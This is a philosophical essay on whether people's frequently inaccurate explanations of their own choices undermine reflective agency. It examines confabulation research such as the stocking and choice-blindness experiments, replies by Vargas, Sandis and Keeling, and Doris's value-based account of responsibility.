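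One could instead make identification a disposition. Miller (2013), in *Identifying with Our Desires*, argues that people typically identify with desires without reflecting on them. So perhaps Nora identifies with a desire if she would accept it on learning about it. It then doesn't matter which desire she imagines she has. The donation is hers if she would laugh and admit that she likes seeing her name in print, but not if she would be mortified. This is almost the same as Doris's test for a defeater, and it leaves little of reflectivism, since Nora never has to reflect. She might also admit her vanity if a kind friend pointed it out but deny it if a rival did, and even the admission could be a new rationalization.

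A more optimistic idea is that endorsing a desire can create it. Velleman's pupil kept misspelling words because he thought of himself as a bad speller, and there is evidence that people's descriptions of themselves can change what they prefer. If thinking of herself as generous makes Nora want to help before she writes the check, and she gives because of that desire, then she has the desire she endorses. If the change comes later, it may explain her next donation but not this one. Endorsing a desire often doesn't create it, however. Frankfurt writes, "We cannot have, simply for the asking, whatever will we want," and his doctor wants to crave the drug but still doesn't crave it.

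A desire that starts with a false belief may also seem suspect. *Practical Self-Deception* points out that people can be tricked into desires and values as well as beliefs, and that the result may be inauthentic even if it makes little sense to call it false. Watson worries that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the wills they want. Frankfurt thinks the origin of a desire doesn't matter as long as the person now takes responsibility for it. His view is convincing for Nora, because if a flattering mistake leads her to care about the residents, she does care about them, but it is much less convincing for people whose rulers designed their desires.

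Finally, a defender of these theories could accept that Nora's donation isn't fully her own. Watson offers some support for this, suggesting that psychoanalytic explanations seem to threaten freedom because they involve motives deeply inaccessible to consciousness, not because those motives have causes. A defender gives up little by accepting this where praise is concerned, since few people admire someone who gives to be seen giving.

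Blame is harder to account for. Suppose a manager humiliates his staff because he enjoys it, but sincerely believes he is upholding standards and would despise anyone who acted from cruelty. If his cruelty isn't his own because he disowns it, his good opinion of himself excuses him, while a colleague who cheerfully admits to being cruel is fully responsible. Frankfurt could answer that disowning a desire takes a conscientious struggle, which the manager has never attempted. But the manager hasn't knowingly accepted the desire either, so it is unclear whether it is his. Vargas suggests that accurate reflection may be necessary only for an ideal form of agency, and that people can be responsible with less. If the manager is blameworthy by this lower standard, it must be for some reason other than having endorsed the desire he acted on.

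## How defenders of reflective agency reply

Several defenses of reflectivism don't dispute the experiments. Vargas, for example, suggests that only an ideal form of agency requires accurate reflection. Two familiar cases are a good test of these defenses. Nisbett and Wilson's shopper had no good reason to call one of four identical pairs of stockings the best. Doris's voter had a reason to give, the candidate's promise, but the order of the names on the ballot decided her vote.

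### Accurate reflection as an ideal

Vargas calls this view normative reflectivism, and thinks reflectivists are mainly describing a goal. Much of the tradition fits this description. Someone can accept the ancient Greek command to know herself without expecting ever to fully succeed. Some interpreters of Kant leave open whether anyone has ever acted as the moral law requires, and philosophers who write about virtue often admit that wise people are rare.

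Vargas compares this ideal with one for romantic love. Suppose ideal love means accepting everything about another person's history and character. Hardly any couple manages this, but the ideal can still guide people, and less perfect love is common and worth having. Similarly, the shopper and the voter fall short of ideal agency, but their failures don't refute the ideal.

Doris objects that it is hard to show that one form of agency is better than another. He imagines a man called Duke, who has access to the relevant reasons but keeps to himself, and argues that Duke's agency is less rich than that of more talkative people. Vargas answers that if Duke recognizes every consideration that matters morally, he has everything responsibility requires, even if he is unsociable. If he misses some because he never talks to anyone, his problem is that he misses them, and conversation matters only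 as a way of learning about them. Vargas adds that an accurate view of oneself seems worth wanting. The voter would probably agree, since she would presumably rather have known what was deciding her vote.

The comparison with love is imperfect because a man who can't accept his wife's past usually knows that he resents it, so he can tell how far he is from the ideal. The voter who falls short of the ideal feels just as she would if she had met it. She can take precautions, such as deciding before she sees the ballot, but she can't tell by reflecting whether they worked.

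The ideal also doesn't settle who is responsible for what. If people can be responsible without accurate reflection, a defender still has to explain what makes them responsible. Vargas returns to the fairly low standard he used against Doris's skeptic, which requires that at least one cause of the action be something the person would accept as reason enough for it. The voter may well meet this standard, since she could learn about ballot order and still think the promise a good reason. The shopper fails it, because nothing about four identical pairs was reason enough to call one the best. These verdicts seem right, but they hardly depend on reflection. On Vargas's own theory of responsibility, a person can respond to moral considerations without being aware that they are influencing her.

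### A capacity that people don't always use

Doris defines reflectivism in terms of judgment and behavior "ordered by" reflection, an ambiguous phrase. It could mean that people must reflect every time they exercise agency, or that agents must be able to control their conduct by reflection, whether or not they do so on a particular occasion. Many Kantians hold something closer to the second view. R. Jay Wallace, for example, bases responsibility on general powers to grasp moral reasons and to control one's behavior in light of them. A driver who brakes for a child without thinking has these powers, so she can deserve credit for braking.

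Ward and Machery (2018) argue in *“Defeaters” don't matter* that people can exercise agency even when defeaters are present, so Doris can't undermine reflectivism just by showing that defeaters exist. He would have to show that some exercises of agency express a person's values without involving reflection. If merely being able to reflect counts as involving reflection, he could hardly show this of any healthy adult. That makes the capacity view very hard to refute, but only because it implies so little about what happens when people act. In *Collaborating agents*, his reply to the commentaries, Doris (2018) maintains that the more optimistic critics don't take the skeptical challenge seriously enough.

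The shopper and the voter both had the capacity to reflect, and the voter may have used it for weeks. But someone who can discount irrelevant influences in general can't discount one she has never heard of. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle, her powers of reflection are intact, but her colleagues don't blame her because she couldn't have known. Her capacities explain why she is the kind of being people can blame, unlike a bee, but they don't settle whether she is to blame for this act. Doris's skeptic is asking about particular acts, so the capacity view leaves much of the challenge unanswered.

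A defender could add that a person needs to know only some of what influences her. *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*, a review of Doris's book and one by Quassim Cassam, points out that whether ignorance of oneself undermines agency depends on how ignorant one is and how much accuracy the reflectivist demands. Its example is the Stroop task, in which people name the color of printed words and recognize red ink faster when the word is "red" than when it is "blue." Someone who doesn't know that the word is slowing her down is still plainly the one naming the color. But the word mostly affects how quickly she gives the right answer, whereas the order of the names on the ballot determined which candidate the voter chose, so a reflectivist who tolerates the first influence still has to decide whether to tolerate the second.

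### Answering "why?" by considering the reasons

Another defense is that the people in the experiments weren't trying to report causes. It draws on Moran's account of self-knowledge, which develops an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about governments and armies, not your own mind, just as you would if they asked whether there will be a war. Philosophers call this transparency, because you answer a question about your mind by looking through it to the world.

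The same procedure can apply to reasons. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, describes someone who looks up the capital of Nicaragua and concludes that it is Managua. She can say at once what she believes and also why, because she has just drawn the conclusion from the website. This extension of Moran's view comes from Matthew Boyle, who holds that anyone who reasons from one thing to another is normally in a position to know why she believes the conclusion. (More recently, Boyle has argued that explicit reflection expresses a more basic self-awareness, which people have before they reflect.)

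On this account, the shopper answers the interviewer by looking for something good about the stockings, and the voter would answer by thinking about her candidate. Each states a reason she endorses, as Bortolotti's Swati did.

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, accuses psychologists of confusing the question of what consideration a person acted on with the question of what explains her action. A disease can be the reason for a cow's death, but it can't be the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the stockings' position can explain a shopper's choice without being the consideration she acted on. Sandis complains that Nisbett and Wilson switch between "reasons," "influences" and "factors," so that a correct answer to one question looks like a wrong answer to the other.

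This criticism of their wording is fair, but it doesn't account for the shoppers' denial that position had any effect. Sandis wants to know exactly what the interviewers asked, since an effect on how the stockings looked differs from an effect on which ones the shoppers chose. Still, the denial was a claim about causes, and some of the shoppers must have been wrong.

Moran also recognizes that transparency works only when a person's attitudes follow her view of the reasons. *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits* defends him against critics who think he makes all self-knowledge transparent, and cites his example of a woman who is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. When she asks herself whether the parent really betrayed her, she may conclude that the parent did not, so she can learn about her anger only from evidence, perhaps with an analyst's help.

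The voter is in a similar position, except that nothing alerts her to it. She can learn what she now regards as a good reason to vote for the candidate by thinking about his merits. But this shows what decided her vote only if her vote depended on those merits, and she can't find out whether it did by thinking about them again.

### Causes that work through a reason

Sandis also makes the bolder claim that hidden causes usually work by making certain considerations seem like good reasons. He imagines a Professor Moody, who believes that he grades essays purely on merit but whose moods affect what he sees in them. When he is gloomy, he finds an essay's reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian and gives the essay a low grade. On a better day he might find the reference imaginative. His mood explains why the essay struck him as pedestrian, but he is still right that his reason for the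 low grade was that it was pedestrian.

The same analysis applies to bias. In Sandis's example, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he thinks Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise only because of an implicit bias about gender. Frank is mistaken about Maureen's typing, but not about why he hired Arno. Sandis thinks the distinction matters in law, because whether someone discriminated for reasons relating to race could affect whether he committed a hate crime.

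He finds support in a test from the 1950s, in which housewives tried three boxes of detergent for a few weeks without knowing that only the boxes differed. Many said that the detergent from the mostly blue box left their clothes looking dirty, and some said that the one from the bright yellow box ruined theirs. They overwhelmingly liked the third, whose colors the researchers considered well balanced. Any who went on to buy it presumably did so because they thought it washed better. The story comes from Vance Packard's popular book about advertising, so it isn't strong evidence, but it shows how the color of a box, which nobody would cite as a reason for choosing a detergent, could influence the choice by changing how well people think the detergent washes.

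If the last pair of stockings looked sheerer to the shopper, she was right about her reason, like Bortolotti's Sylvia. Keeling finds it odd to suppose that identical stockings looked different from the start, and suspects that if people did come to prefer a pair for its sheerness, they did so later. Keeling adds that even if sheerness was the shopper's reason, the shopper overstated its role in her choice.

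Defending the voter's answer depends on a distinction that Sandis draws in discussing Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations. Bernays thought that people who bought cars were wrong about their motives, because they said they wanted to get around but were really following the custom of their group. Sandis replies that explaining why a man bought a car differs from explaining why he bought a car instead of a piano. The candidate's promise and the order of the names may likewise answer different questions about the vote. This defense works best if being listed first made the promise seem more impressive, and less well if the voter couldn't decide and simply marked the top name.

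In the favorable version of each case, the person is right about her motivating reason and meets the accuracy condition. Professor Moody, for example, reflects and can accurately state his reasons for a grade. But his mood still controls the outcome, since the same essay would have earned a better grade on another day. His mood is also still a defeater, because he would never accept it as a reason for a low grade. So Sandis can save the accuracy condition, but not reflectivism's further claim that people who meet it govern their conduct by reflection.

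Sandis concedes that people sometimes invent reasons. His examples include hypnosis and the students who couldn't defend their verdict on Julie and Mark, and he suggests that choice blindness may be another example. He thinks people in such cases have no reason at all, so they haven't misidentified one. This is a smaller concession than admitting that people are usually wrong about their reasons, but it still helps Doris's skeptic, because people who had no reason can feel sure they had one.

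### An obligation to know one's reasons

Keeling accepts that the shopper confabulated and argues that this is evidence for a kind of self-knowledge. She thinks people have a rational obligation to explain their own attitudes by citing their motivating reasons, and to know that these are their reasons. If you ask a friend why she thinks Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, you expect her to mention a website or a book. You would find it strange if she said "no reason," or described how her visual system had processed a screen. Someone who prefers an expensive yogurt because the advertisements made it look sophisticated would also sound odd if she said so, because people expect her to talk about the flavor.

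On Keeling's account, people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation. When they had no motivating reason, this desire leads them to give too much weight to signs that they had one and to ignore signs that they didn't. The shopper overlooks that the pairs look the same and that she can't remember weighing their merits. This would make confabulation a form of self-deception, whereas Bortolotti distinguishes the two and attributes no such motive to Roberto.

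Keeling argues that her theory explains several patterns better than its rivals. People who confabulate usually cite reasons and seldom causes. In the moral survey, people who found themselves defending a view they had rejected said things like "no one should have to get hurt," not that their parents had drummed the view into them. People also confabulate in private, which a wish to avoid embarrassment in front of others can't easily explain. Timothy Wilson and three colleagues found participants doing this in 1989 even though they had assured them that nobody would read their explanations.

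People also seem to confabulate reasons more readily for themselves than for others. In a study by Bertram Malle and two colleagues, people explained what they and someone close to them had done during a conflict, and outsiders then explained the same behavior. People gave more reasons and fewer background causes for their own behavior than the outsiders did. In another study, by Emily Pronin and colleagues, pairs of people took a test, and the researchers told one she had done well and the other she had done badly. Those told they had done well rated the test more highly. When they learned that people tend to show this self-serving bias, they were more likely to think it had affected their partner than themselves.

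This difference would be surprising if people explained themselves and others by the same kind of inference, as Nisbett and Wilson believed. People do not seem to be misled by the extra information they have about their own thoughts, since participants' judgments barely changed when Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave them a report of what the other person had been thinking. Keeling acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people confabulate more about themselves than about others.

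Keeling uses confabulation to argue that people ought to know their reasons, whereas psychologists usually take it as evidence that people have no special way of knowing them. She argues that if nearly everyone behaves as though they ought to know their reasons, the simplest and most charitable explanation is that they ought to. This would be expected if Moran and Boyle are right that people relate to their beliefs and preferences as things they are answerable for, rather than as facts they happen to observe.

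Her explanation of confabulation is more convincing than this conclusion. In many societies, men have felt obliged to avenge insults, but their shared conviction is poor evidence that they really were obliged to. People might also expect explanations from one another just because this makes everyone more predictable. Keeling accepts that the obligation doesn't apply to cravings or to trivial matters such as which way to stir one's tea. Choosing among identical stockings seems similarly trivial, although the interviewer did ask which pair was best, which calls for a reason. The obligation applies more clearly to the voter, since people think a vote should be based on reasons.

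Suppose people do have an obligation to know their reasons. They can have it even if they often fail to meet it, just as people who break promises were still obliged to keep them. But only an agent can break a promise, and breaking one doesn't make someone less of an agent. Likewise, if the shopper failed to meet an obligation to know her reasons, she was an agent when she failed. Keeling's argument therefore supports accuracy as a standard for agents, but counts against accuracy as a condition for being an agent.

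Her theory also implies, uncomfortably for reflectivists, that those who care most about the standard may be the most likely to violate it without noticing, because the desire to know one's reasons makes people invent them. Velleman's reading of the tedious-task experiment had a similar implication. Keeling allows that self-knowledge may be no more reliable than knowledge of other people.

### What remains of the accuracy condition

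Vargas doubts that Doris needs to defeat every form of reflectivism. Doris thinks there are several ways to be a responsible agent, so he could accept accurate reflection as one of them. Doris's own proposal, which connects agency with a person's values, also faces a version of the problem he raises for others. Doris holds that people express their values partly through the explanations they give one another, including false ones. Vargas asks why such explanations should express anything more than what a listener will accept. The voter might tell one neighbor that she cares about national greatness and another that she cares about jobs. If other people's expectations help determine her values, it is harder to see why those values are hers. So Doris still has to explain how what people say about themselves is connected with what they do.

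The defenses of reflectivism also differ in how much of the accuracy condition they preserve.

| Defense | Accuracy condition | The shopper | The voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes work through reasons | Kept, but covers only the considerations a person acts on | Meets it if the last pair looked better to her | Meets it if the order made the promise seem weightier |
| Accurate reflection is an ideal | Weakened to a goal | Falls short, harmlessly | Falls short, but may be responsible |
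| People ought to know their reasons | Weakened to an obligation | Fails to meet it | Fails to meet it if the promise wasn't her reason |
| Agency requires only the capacity to reflect | Given up | Is an agent | Is an agent, with an excuse for being swayed |
| People state reasons they endorse | Given up as a claim about causes | Gives a bad justification | May give a good one |

A reflectivist would ideally want a condition for agency that is strict enough to exclude hidden influences but that ordinary people still often meet. Sandis's version is easy to meet because it leaves out what made a consideration seem important. Vargas's ideal and Keeling's obligation are more demanding, but people can fail to meet either and still be agents. So none of these defenses shows that agency requires people to be right about what determined their actions.

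Reflection can still matter without the accuracy condition. A voter who has thought hard about both candidates is less likely to reach the booth undecided, and so less likely to be swayed by the order of the names on the ballot, even if she could never accurately describe her motives.

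## What false self-explanations can do for a person

Doris's voter is wrong about what decided her vote, but her explanation may influence how she votes in the future. If she has told her neighbors that she cares about national greatness, they may expect her to judge the next candidate by that standard, and she may start doing so. Her explanation would then predict her later votes quite well, even though it misdescribes the one she has already cast. Several philosophers think that explaining oneself is partly a way of producing such effects.

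### Living up to an explanation

Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, contrast two things people do when they talk about beliefs and desires. Mindreading is working out what someone thinks or wants. Mindshaping is changing a mind, one's own or another's, so that it fits a description or norm. Metapsychology credits Matteo Mameli with coining the term "mindshaping" in 2001, and describes a baby, Larissa, whose babbling happens to sound like "mama." Larissa means nothing by the sound, but her mother responds as if Larissa were calling her. If her mother keeps doing this, Larissa will learn to use the sound as a call.

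The idea owes much to the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki. In *What Is Mindshaping?* (2026), he argues that mindreading alone can't explain how people cooperate so well with strangers, because any behavior is compatible with countless combinations of beliefs and desires. He thinks people manage because imitation, teaching, social norms and the stories they tell about themselves have made them more alike, and because they adjust their behavior to fit roles that others recognize. He admits it is hard to explain how people could shape one another to meet expectations if they couldn't already read minds fairly well. In an earlier paper, *Self-interpretation as software* (2018), he compares people's ideas of themselves to computer programs. We judge a program by what it gets the computer to do, and he thinks false ideas of oneself persist because of what they get people to do.

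In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, Victoria McGeer (2007) says that when people state what they believe or want, others hold them to it, and they learn to hold themselves to it too. If their words and actions don't match, they can retract what they said, apologize or act differently. McGeer says that people have "maker's knowledge" of their attitudes because they help to make those attitudes what they are.

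Moran holds a similar view, but he thinks people make up their minds by deliberating. Strijbos and de Bruin doubt that this is enough. They imagine a parent who repeatedly concludes that his children matter more than a promotion but keeps working late. Eventually his spouse stops listening to his conclusions and wants him to find out what keeps him at the office and do something about it. Moran thinks that managing oneself like this means treating one's own mind as if it were someone else's, but the parent would be taking more responsibility for what he says he values.

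Strijbos and de Bruin then apply the idea to confabulation. They imagine a version of Nisbett and Wilson's experiment in which the stockings really differ. A shopper picks a pair because of its position but says she chose it for its knitting pattern. Afterwards she remembers the pattern, buys only stockings that have it and recommends them to friends. Strijbos and de Bruin argue that she has made it true that she prefers this pattern, and has earned the right to be believed when she says so.

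They also suggest that she might have created her reason during the experiment, so that she did choose the first pair for its pattern. This goes too far, because what she buys next year can't change what made her pick those stockings. It has become true that she likes the pattern, but it is still false that she chose that pair for its pattern, and the accuracy condition is about claims regarding why she chose.

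On their view, people can also confabulate about the future, by claiming a belief or preference that they can't live up to. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss, give reasons that don't fit their past and that they can't act on later. They don't keep journals or ask others to help them remember, because they don't realize they need to. Bortolotti thinks it is too demanding to judge healthy people's self-knowledge by what they do next. A shopper who praises the softness of one pair of stockings may choose a rougher pair next time because her taste isn't settled. That seems right about stockings, but a parent who says he puts his children first should expect people to check whether he does.

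### Choosing the wrong face again

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether a mistaken belief about a choice affects later choices by adding a second round to their card trick in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Forty people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs. They explained six of their choices, but the experimenter had secretly swapped the faces in three of those six. After rating both faces in these pairs, they chose from all 15 pairs again, without any swaps or explanations. The table shows how often they stuck with their original choice.

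| Pairs that participants had explained | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| Swap | 56.6% |
| – participant noticed it | 82.5% |
| – participant didn't notice it | 43.8% |

People chose the face they had originally rejected 56% of the time after a swap they had missed, compared with 7% when there had been no swap. Those who noticed a swap may have had stronger preferences to begin with, so comparing all the swapped pairs with all the others is safer. The difference is still large. At the end, participants rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points above the other when there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points above after a swap.

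Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more, but many of their experiments had a statistical flaw. Participants usually rated some items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to go up. Chen and Risen pointed out that this can happen even if choosing has no effect. Suppose a woman slightly prefers one painting to another but happens to give them the same rating. She will probably choose the one she prefers and rate it higher next time, because her choice and her second rating both reflect a preference she had all along. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people rate paintings twice before choosing. The second ratings had already shifted in favor of the painting they later chose.

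The card trick avoids this problem. The experimenter swapped half of the explained pairs at random, so the face a participant received did not depend on which one she had preferred. Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided it by having people choose between two vacation destinations after telling them that the names had flashed on a screen too briefly to see, when only nonsense symbols had appeared. People still gave higher ratings to the destination they thought they had chosen, and some of these changes lasted up to three years. But studies that avoid the problem have generally found small effects, averaging 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for the faces.

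Participants also spent longer looking at the faces they had to explain, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. Johansson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with two groups of 20 people. One group did the card trick again, and chose the same face 83% of the time without a swap and 62% of the time with one. The other group just looked at one face from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen it. They made the same choice 88% of the time after looking at the face they had chosen and 78% after looking at the one they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues conclude that familiarity can't be the explanation. But each percentage comes from only 60 choices, and the difference between the two drops, about 22 points and 10 points, could easily be due to chance, so familiarity may well explain part of the effect.

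The experiment also doesn't show that the reasons people gave had any influence. Someone who explained a swapped choice by praising the woman's dark hair might choose that woman again without favoring dark-haired women in other pairs. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of believing one has made a choice from the effect of explaining it.

Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, separated the effect of accepting a false answer from the effect of arguing for it in a 2018 study of political attitudes. They secretly reversed some of the participants' survey answers. Some participants only had to confirm the answers, while others also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. A week later, both groups had shifted toward the false answers, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given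 arguments. The result held in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people.

This is better evidence for mindshaping than the experiment with faces, because giving reasons made a difference. But it measured survey answers, and a week is a short time. Nobody held the participants to their new opinions, as McGeer's account suggests people would in ordinary life. Some participants may also have noticed a reversal without mentioning it, and stuck to the false answer to seem consistent.

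### Epistemic innocence

The shopper's false explanation gave her a preference, but it didn't obviously help her to learn anything. Bortolotti and another philosopher, Ema Sullivan-Bissett, argue that confabulation sometimes does help people learn. Summarizing her argument for Imperfect Cognitions (2015), Sullivan-Bissett calls a faulty belief or explanation epistemically innocent if it meets two conditions:

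1. It gives the person a significant epistemic benefit, such as a better chance of acquiring true beliefs.
2. She could not have had that benefit otherwise, because less faulty alternatives are in some sense unavailable to her at the time.

An explanation is innocent in this sense if it does some good that nothing better could have done. That doesn't make it good or free of faults.

In Sullivan-Bissett's example, Roger is choosing whom to interview for a job and rejects all the women. One of them, Katie, has a résumé at least as good as those of some men he invites, and he would have invited her if it had carried a man's name. Roger considers himself an egalitarian and says that Katie's résumé was weaker. Sullivan-Bissett argues that this explanation could be beneficial because it keeps his beliefs about himself consistent and gives his colleagues a definite claim to challenge.

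The first benefit is doubtful. Roger believes he treats women fairly but knows he rejected them all, and he reconciles these beliefs by adding a false belief about Katie. He would learn more by noticing the conflict. The second benefit is more convincing, because a colleague can use Katie's résumé to show him he is wrong.

This depends, however, on the confabulation being easy to check. Suppose the man Roger prefers does have more experience, though that isn't why Roger prefers him. His explanation is like Freya's claim about the softer nightgown. Bortolotti considers such cases less harmful because the person doesn't acquire a false belief about the options. But they are harder to correct, since a colleague who checks the résumés will find that what Roger says about the candidates is true.

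Bortolotti adds that explanations help people see themselves as competent and coherent, which encourages them to pursue their goals, including learning. In a study she cites, graduates looking for work who played down changes in their preferences felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable job offers. Murray and Finocchiaro, in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, accept much of this account but question some of her evidence. They emphasize social benefits instead, arguing that confabulation makes people more predictable and their relationships more resilient.

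### Could people just say they don't know?

The second condition is harder to meet. Roger may be unable to give the true explanation, but he could apparently say "I don't know," which would be more accurate than the explanation he gives and might also start a useful conversation.

Bortolotti replies that the effect of answering "I don't know" depends on how people understand it. If they take it to mean that there is a reason and Roger hasn't found it, she agrees that it could encourage discussion even more than a confabulation would. If they take it to mean that he chose at random, the conversation may end there. She also thinks this answer would do less to support a person's sense of being a competent decision maker.

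This reply weakens the case for confabulation. Roger could prevent the misunderstanding and invite the same feedback without making a false claim if he said, "I'm not sure what put me off. Would you look at her résumé again?" Confabulating would then have only the advantage of making him feel more competent, which is an epistemic benefit only if the feeling leads him to learn something.

Bortolotti can also say that people don't admit ignorance because they don't know that they are ignorant. She uses Sullivan-Bissett's distinction between three ways an accurate explanation can be unavailable. A shopper who has never heard of position effects lacks the information. Someone else may have heard of them but find them too implausible to take seriously. Roger may have a motive for not considering that he is biased.

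The shopper has the best excuse for a false explanation, because she feels that she knows why she chose, and it would be odd to expect her to say "I don't know." Even so, some people admit that they have no reason, as nearly a fifth of participants did in several studies of moral dumbfounding. Anyone who has learned how often people explain their choices wrongly can at least hedge by saying "I think it was the color."

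Roger's excuse is weaker. If not wanting to recognize something is enough to make it unavailable, the second condition is too easy to meet. A man who doesn't open his bank statements because he dreads seeing his balance has also made the truth unavailable to himself, but few people would call his belief that he can afford a vacation innocent. Sullivan-Bissett might answer that Roger isn't deliberately avoiding anything. That would make him less blameworthy, but it wouldn't show that he needed the false explanation to learn.

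### Believing that one's efforts will work

Doris describes a more practical benefit, which doesn't depend on anyone correcting the mistake. An exaggerated sense of control can motivate people to make an effort, which may succeed, though not as well as they expected. Doris imagines a Professor Drudge, a mediocre scholar who works long hours because he thinks he is talented. The hours improve his work enough that others call him talented too. If Drudge values his professional standing, his mistake has helped him act on his values.

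Doris supports this with a 1993 study of cancer patients. Patients who felt more in control were less likely to be anxious or depressed, and the relationship was stronger among those in worse physical condition, who presumably had less control. Since psychological and physical well-being tend to go together, Doris is tempted to conclude that feeling in control is good for health. But the study found only a correlation, and patients who are coping well may feel more in control as a result.

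Doris's other example is marriage. One group of researchers found that almost all satisfied spouses had positive illusions. Married people put their own chance of divorce at 10% on average, and the most common answer was zero, whereas scientific estimates often fall between 40% and 60%. Doris also cites evidence that couples counseling works, and suggests that people in a troubled marriage will make an effort only if they think it can help.

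The belief that one will never divorce and the belief that counseling can help are separate, and they may have opposite effects. A man who is certain he will never divorce has less reason to go to counseling. Couples go because they believe it can help, and according to the studies Doris cites, it can. Suppose a couple would go if they thought counseling had at least a 30% chance of saving their marriage. If the real chance is 40%, they don't need an illusion. If it is 20% and they think it is 50%, they go because of the illusion, even though by their own standard the chance is too low. So exaggerated hopes are most useful to people who would otherwise be too discouraged to act on realistic ones. There are probably many such people, especially among the seriously ill.

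Most of these illusions also concern the person's abilities or prospects, not her motives. Drudge could be wrong about his talent and still know exactly why he stays late. Another of Doris's examples is closer to confabulation. A woman who thinks of herself as someone who keeps her promises may keep one partly for that reason, even if she hasn't been especially reliable in the past. Perhaps she kept her earlier promises only when someone was likely to check, and misunderstood why she kept them. Her flattering explanation could still lead her to keep a promise that nobody will check.

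### When the explanation makes things worse

An unflattering story can work in the same way. Suppose a boy fails a test because he slept badly, but decides that he is bad at math. His parents stop expecting him to do well, he stops studying, and after a year he really is bad at math. Like Velleman's bad speller, he has come to fit a description that he would have been better off without. Mindshaping makes people fit descriptions of themselves, whether or not those descriptions are good for them.

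The philosopher Elly Vintiadis raises a more serious case in a commentary that Bortolotti discusses in The Brains Blog's *Confabulation*. A woman whose partner hits her says that he had too much to drink, or that all couples fight. These explanations preserve her sense of agency, and if she shares them, someone might tell her that she is being abused. But where such violence is common, her friends may agree with her. Bortolotti answers that an explanation is only potentially epistemically innocent, and that whether it becomes so depends partly on who hears it. This is reasonable, but it leaves Bortolotti with a modest claim, since almost any mistake could be useful if the right person heard it and objected.

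Bortolotti also acknowledges that a confabulated explanation makes bias harder to detect. Roger's colleagues can check his explanation, but having one gives him a reason to stop looking for bias himself. In the political experiment, people who argued for an opinion they had never held moved further toward it, so defending his decision to a skeptical colleague may make Roger more convinced that Katie was unqualified.

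Strijbos and de Bruin recommend precautions against hidden influences, such as changing how one handles job applications. But people can take such precautions only if they suspect an influence, and a satisfying explanation makes them less likely to suspect one. Even if Roger suspects nothing, his colleagues might, and they can hold him to his claim that experience matters most when the next résumés arrive. If he then judges every applicant by experience, his false explanation of the last decision will have made the next one fairer.

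## Agency and responsibility without accurate self-knowledge

Roger could come to act on a value that he first cited by mistake. Doris builds his own theory of agency around such possibilities. He thinks people can be responsible agents even if they know little about why they act, as long as their actions express their values.

### From responsibility to values

Doris starts with the emotions people direct at one another, such as gratitude, indignation and admiration, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes. A friend's kindness deserves gratitude and a beautiful rainbow doesn't, because the kindness is something she did. Doris explains this difference in three steps:

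1. A person exercises responsible agency when she directs her own behavior.
2. She directs her own behavior when it expresses her values.
3. Her values are desires that move her fairly reliably, that she allows to settle her plans, and that she is willing to use in defending those plans.

On this account, a smoker who guiltily gives in to a craving isn't directing his own behavior, but he is when he resists the next one because he values his health. Doris is also directing his own behavior when he eats the salt-caramel donut, since he is often willing to cite pleasure as a reason for what he does. So a person's values aren't the same as their better judgment.

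None of the steps requires accurate reflection. Watson, whose theory Doris adapts, identified values by what a person would say in a calm and honest moment. But Doris thinks people can hold values and even plans without realizing it, as they acknowledge when they say, "I guess that was my plan all along."

Doris's main example is a man who says something hurtful out of cruelty but believes he is being honest. Suppose this man, Carl, tells a friend in front of her new colleagues that nobody else applied for her job. She can reply that, whatever he thought he was doing, he wanted to hurt her. Doris finds it implausible that someone who does what matters to him, because it matters to him, is not acting as a responsible agent.

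But Carl's cruelty doesn't clearly fit the definition of a value. He would never defend the remark by saying that he likes hurting people, so his cruelty looks more like a defeater. Doris suggests a possible answer in a footnote, noting that people often deny treating something as a reason when they do. Perhaps Carl remembers his friend's face, thinks that she had it coming, and looks forward to the next opportunity. He would then be using her pain to justify himself without calling it cruelty. This answer works only if Carl has such thoughts. If he would be horrified to learn what moved him, the theory seems to excuse him.

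### How other people help

Doris also rejects individualism, the view that people reason best on their own. He notes that seatbelt laws and campaigns against smoking have helped people protect the health they value, but he accepts that giving in to a law or an advertisement hardly looks like agency. His main example is therefore psychotherapy, which people seek out and take an active part in.

Doris argues that therapy can help a client act on her values even if neither she nor her therapist understands her mind correctly. She may come to therapy because her marriage is failing or her bills are piling up. Outcome studies suggest that working on such problems with a therapist often relieves depression and anxiety, and she presumably values feeling better and coping better. The theory that guides the therapist seems to make little difference to the outcome, but clients tend to do better when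 they have a good relationship with their therapist. Doris even suggests that clients who spend their sessions talking about sports may benefit.

This is good evidence that people can improve their lives without accurate self-knowledge. It is weaker evidence about agency, since a pill can also relieve depression, and its effect on the brain is not an exercise of the patient's agency. Therapy differs because the client decides to go and helps direct the work, which usually requires her to think about what is wrong with her life. So reflection may still be important even if much of it is mistaken. Lambert and Dennett add that therapy is a strange model for agency in general, because it is a recent invention that few people have used.

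Friends can also help people recognize what they value. One may notice that a man is always gloomy after a day at his "dream job," and a former partner may remark that a woman seems happier with someone new. Alfano describes how such exchanges can shape values as well as reveal them. Suppose a woman says she is ambitious, and her brother points out that she has turned down two promotions to keep coaching a school team. She answers that perhaps she cares most about teaching. She may have discovered a value or made a vague inclination more definite, and it may be impossible to tell which. Alfano thinks a good listener can simplify or even distort a person's existing values and inclinations, but doesn't invent them.

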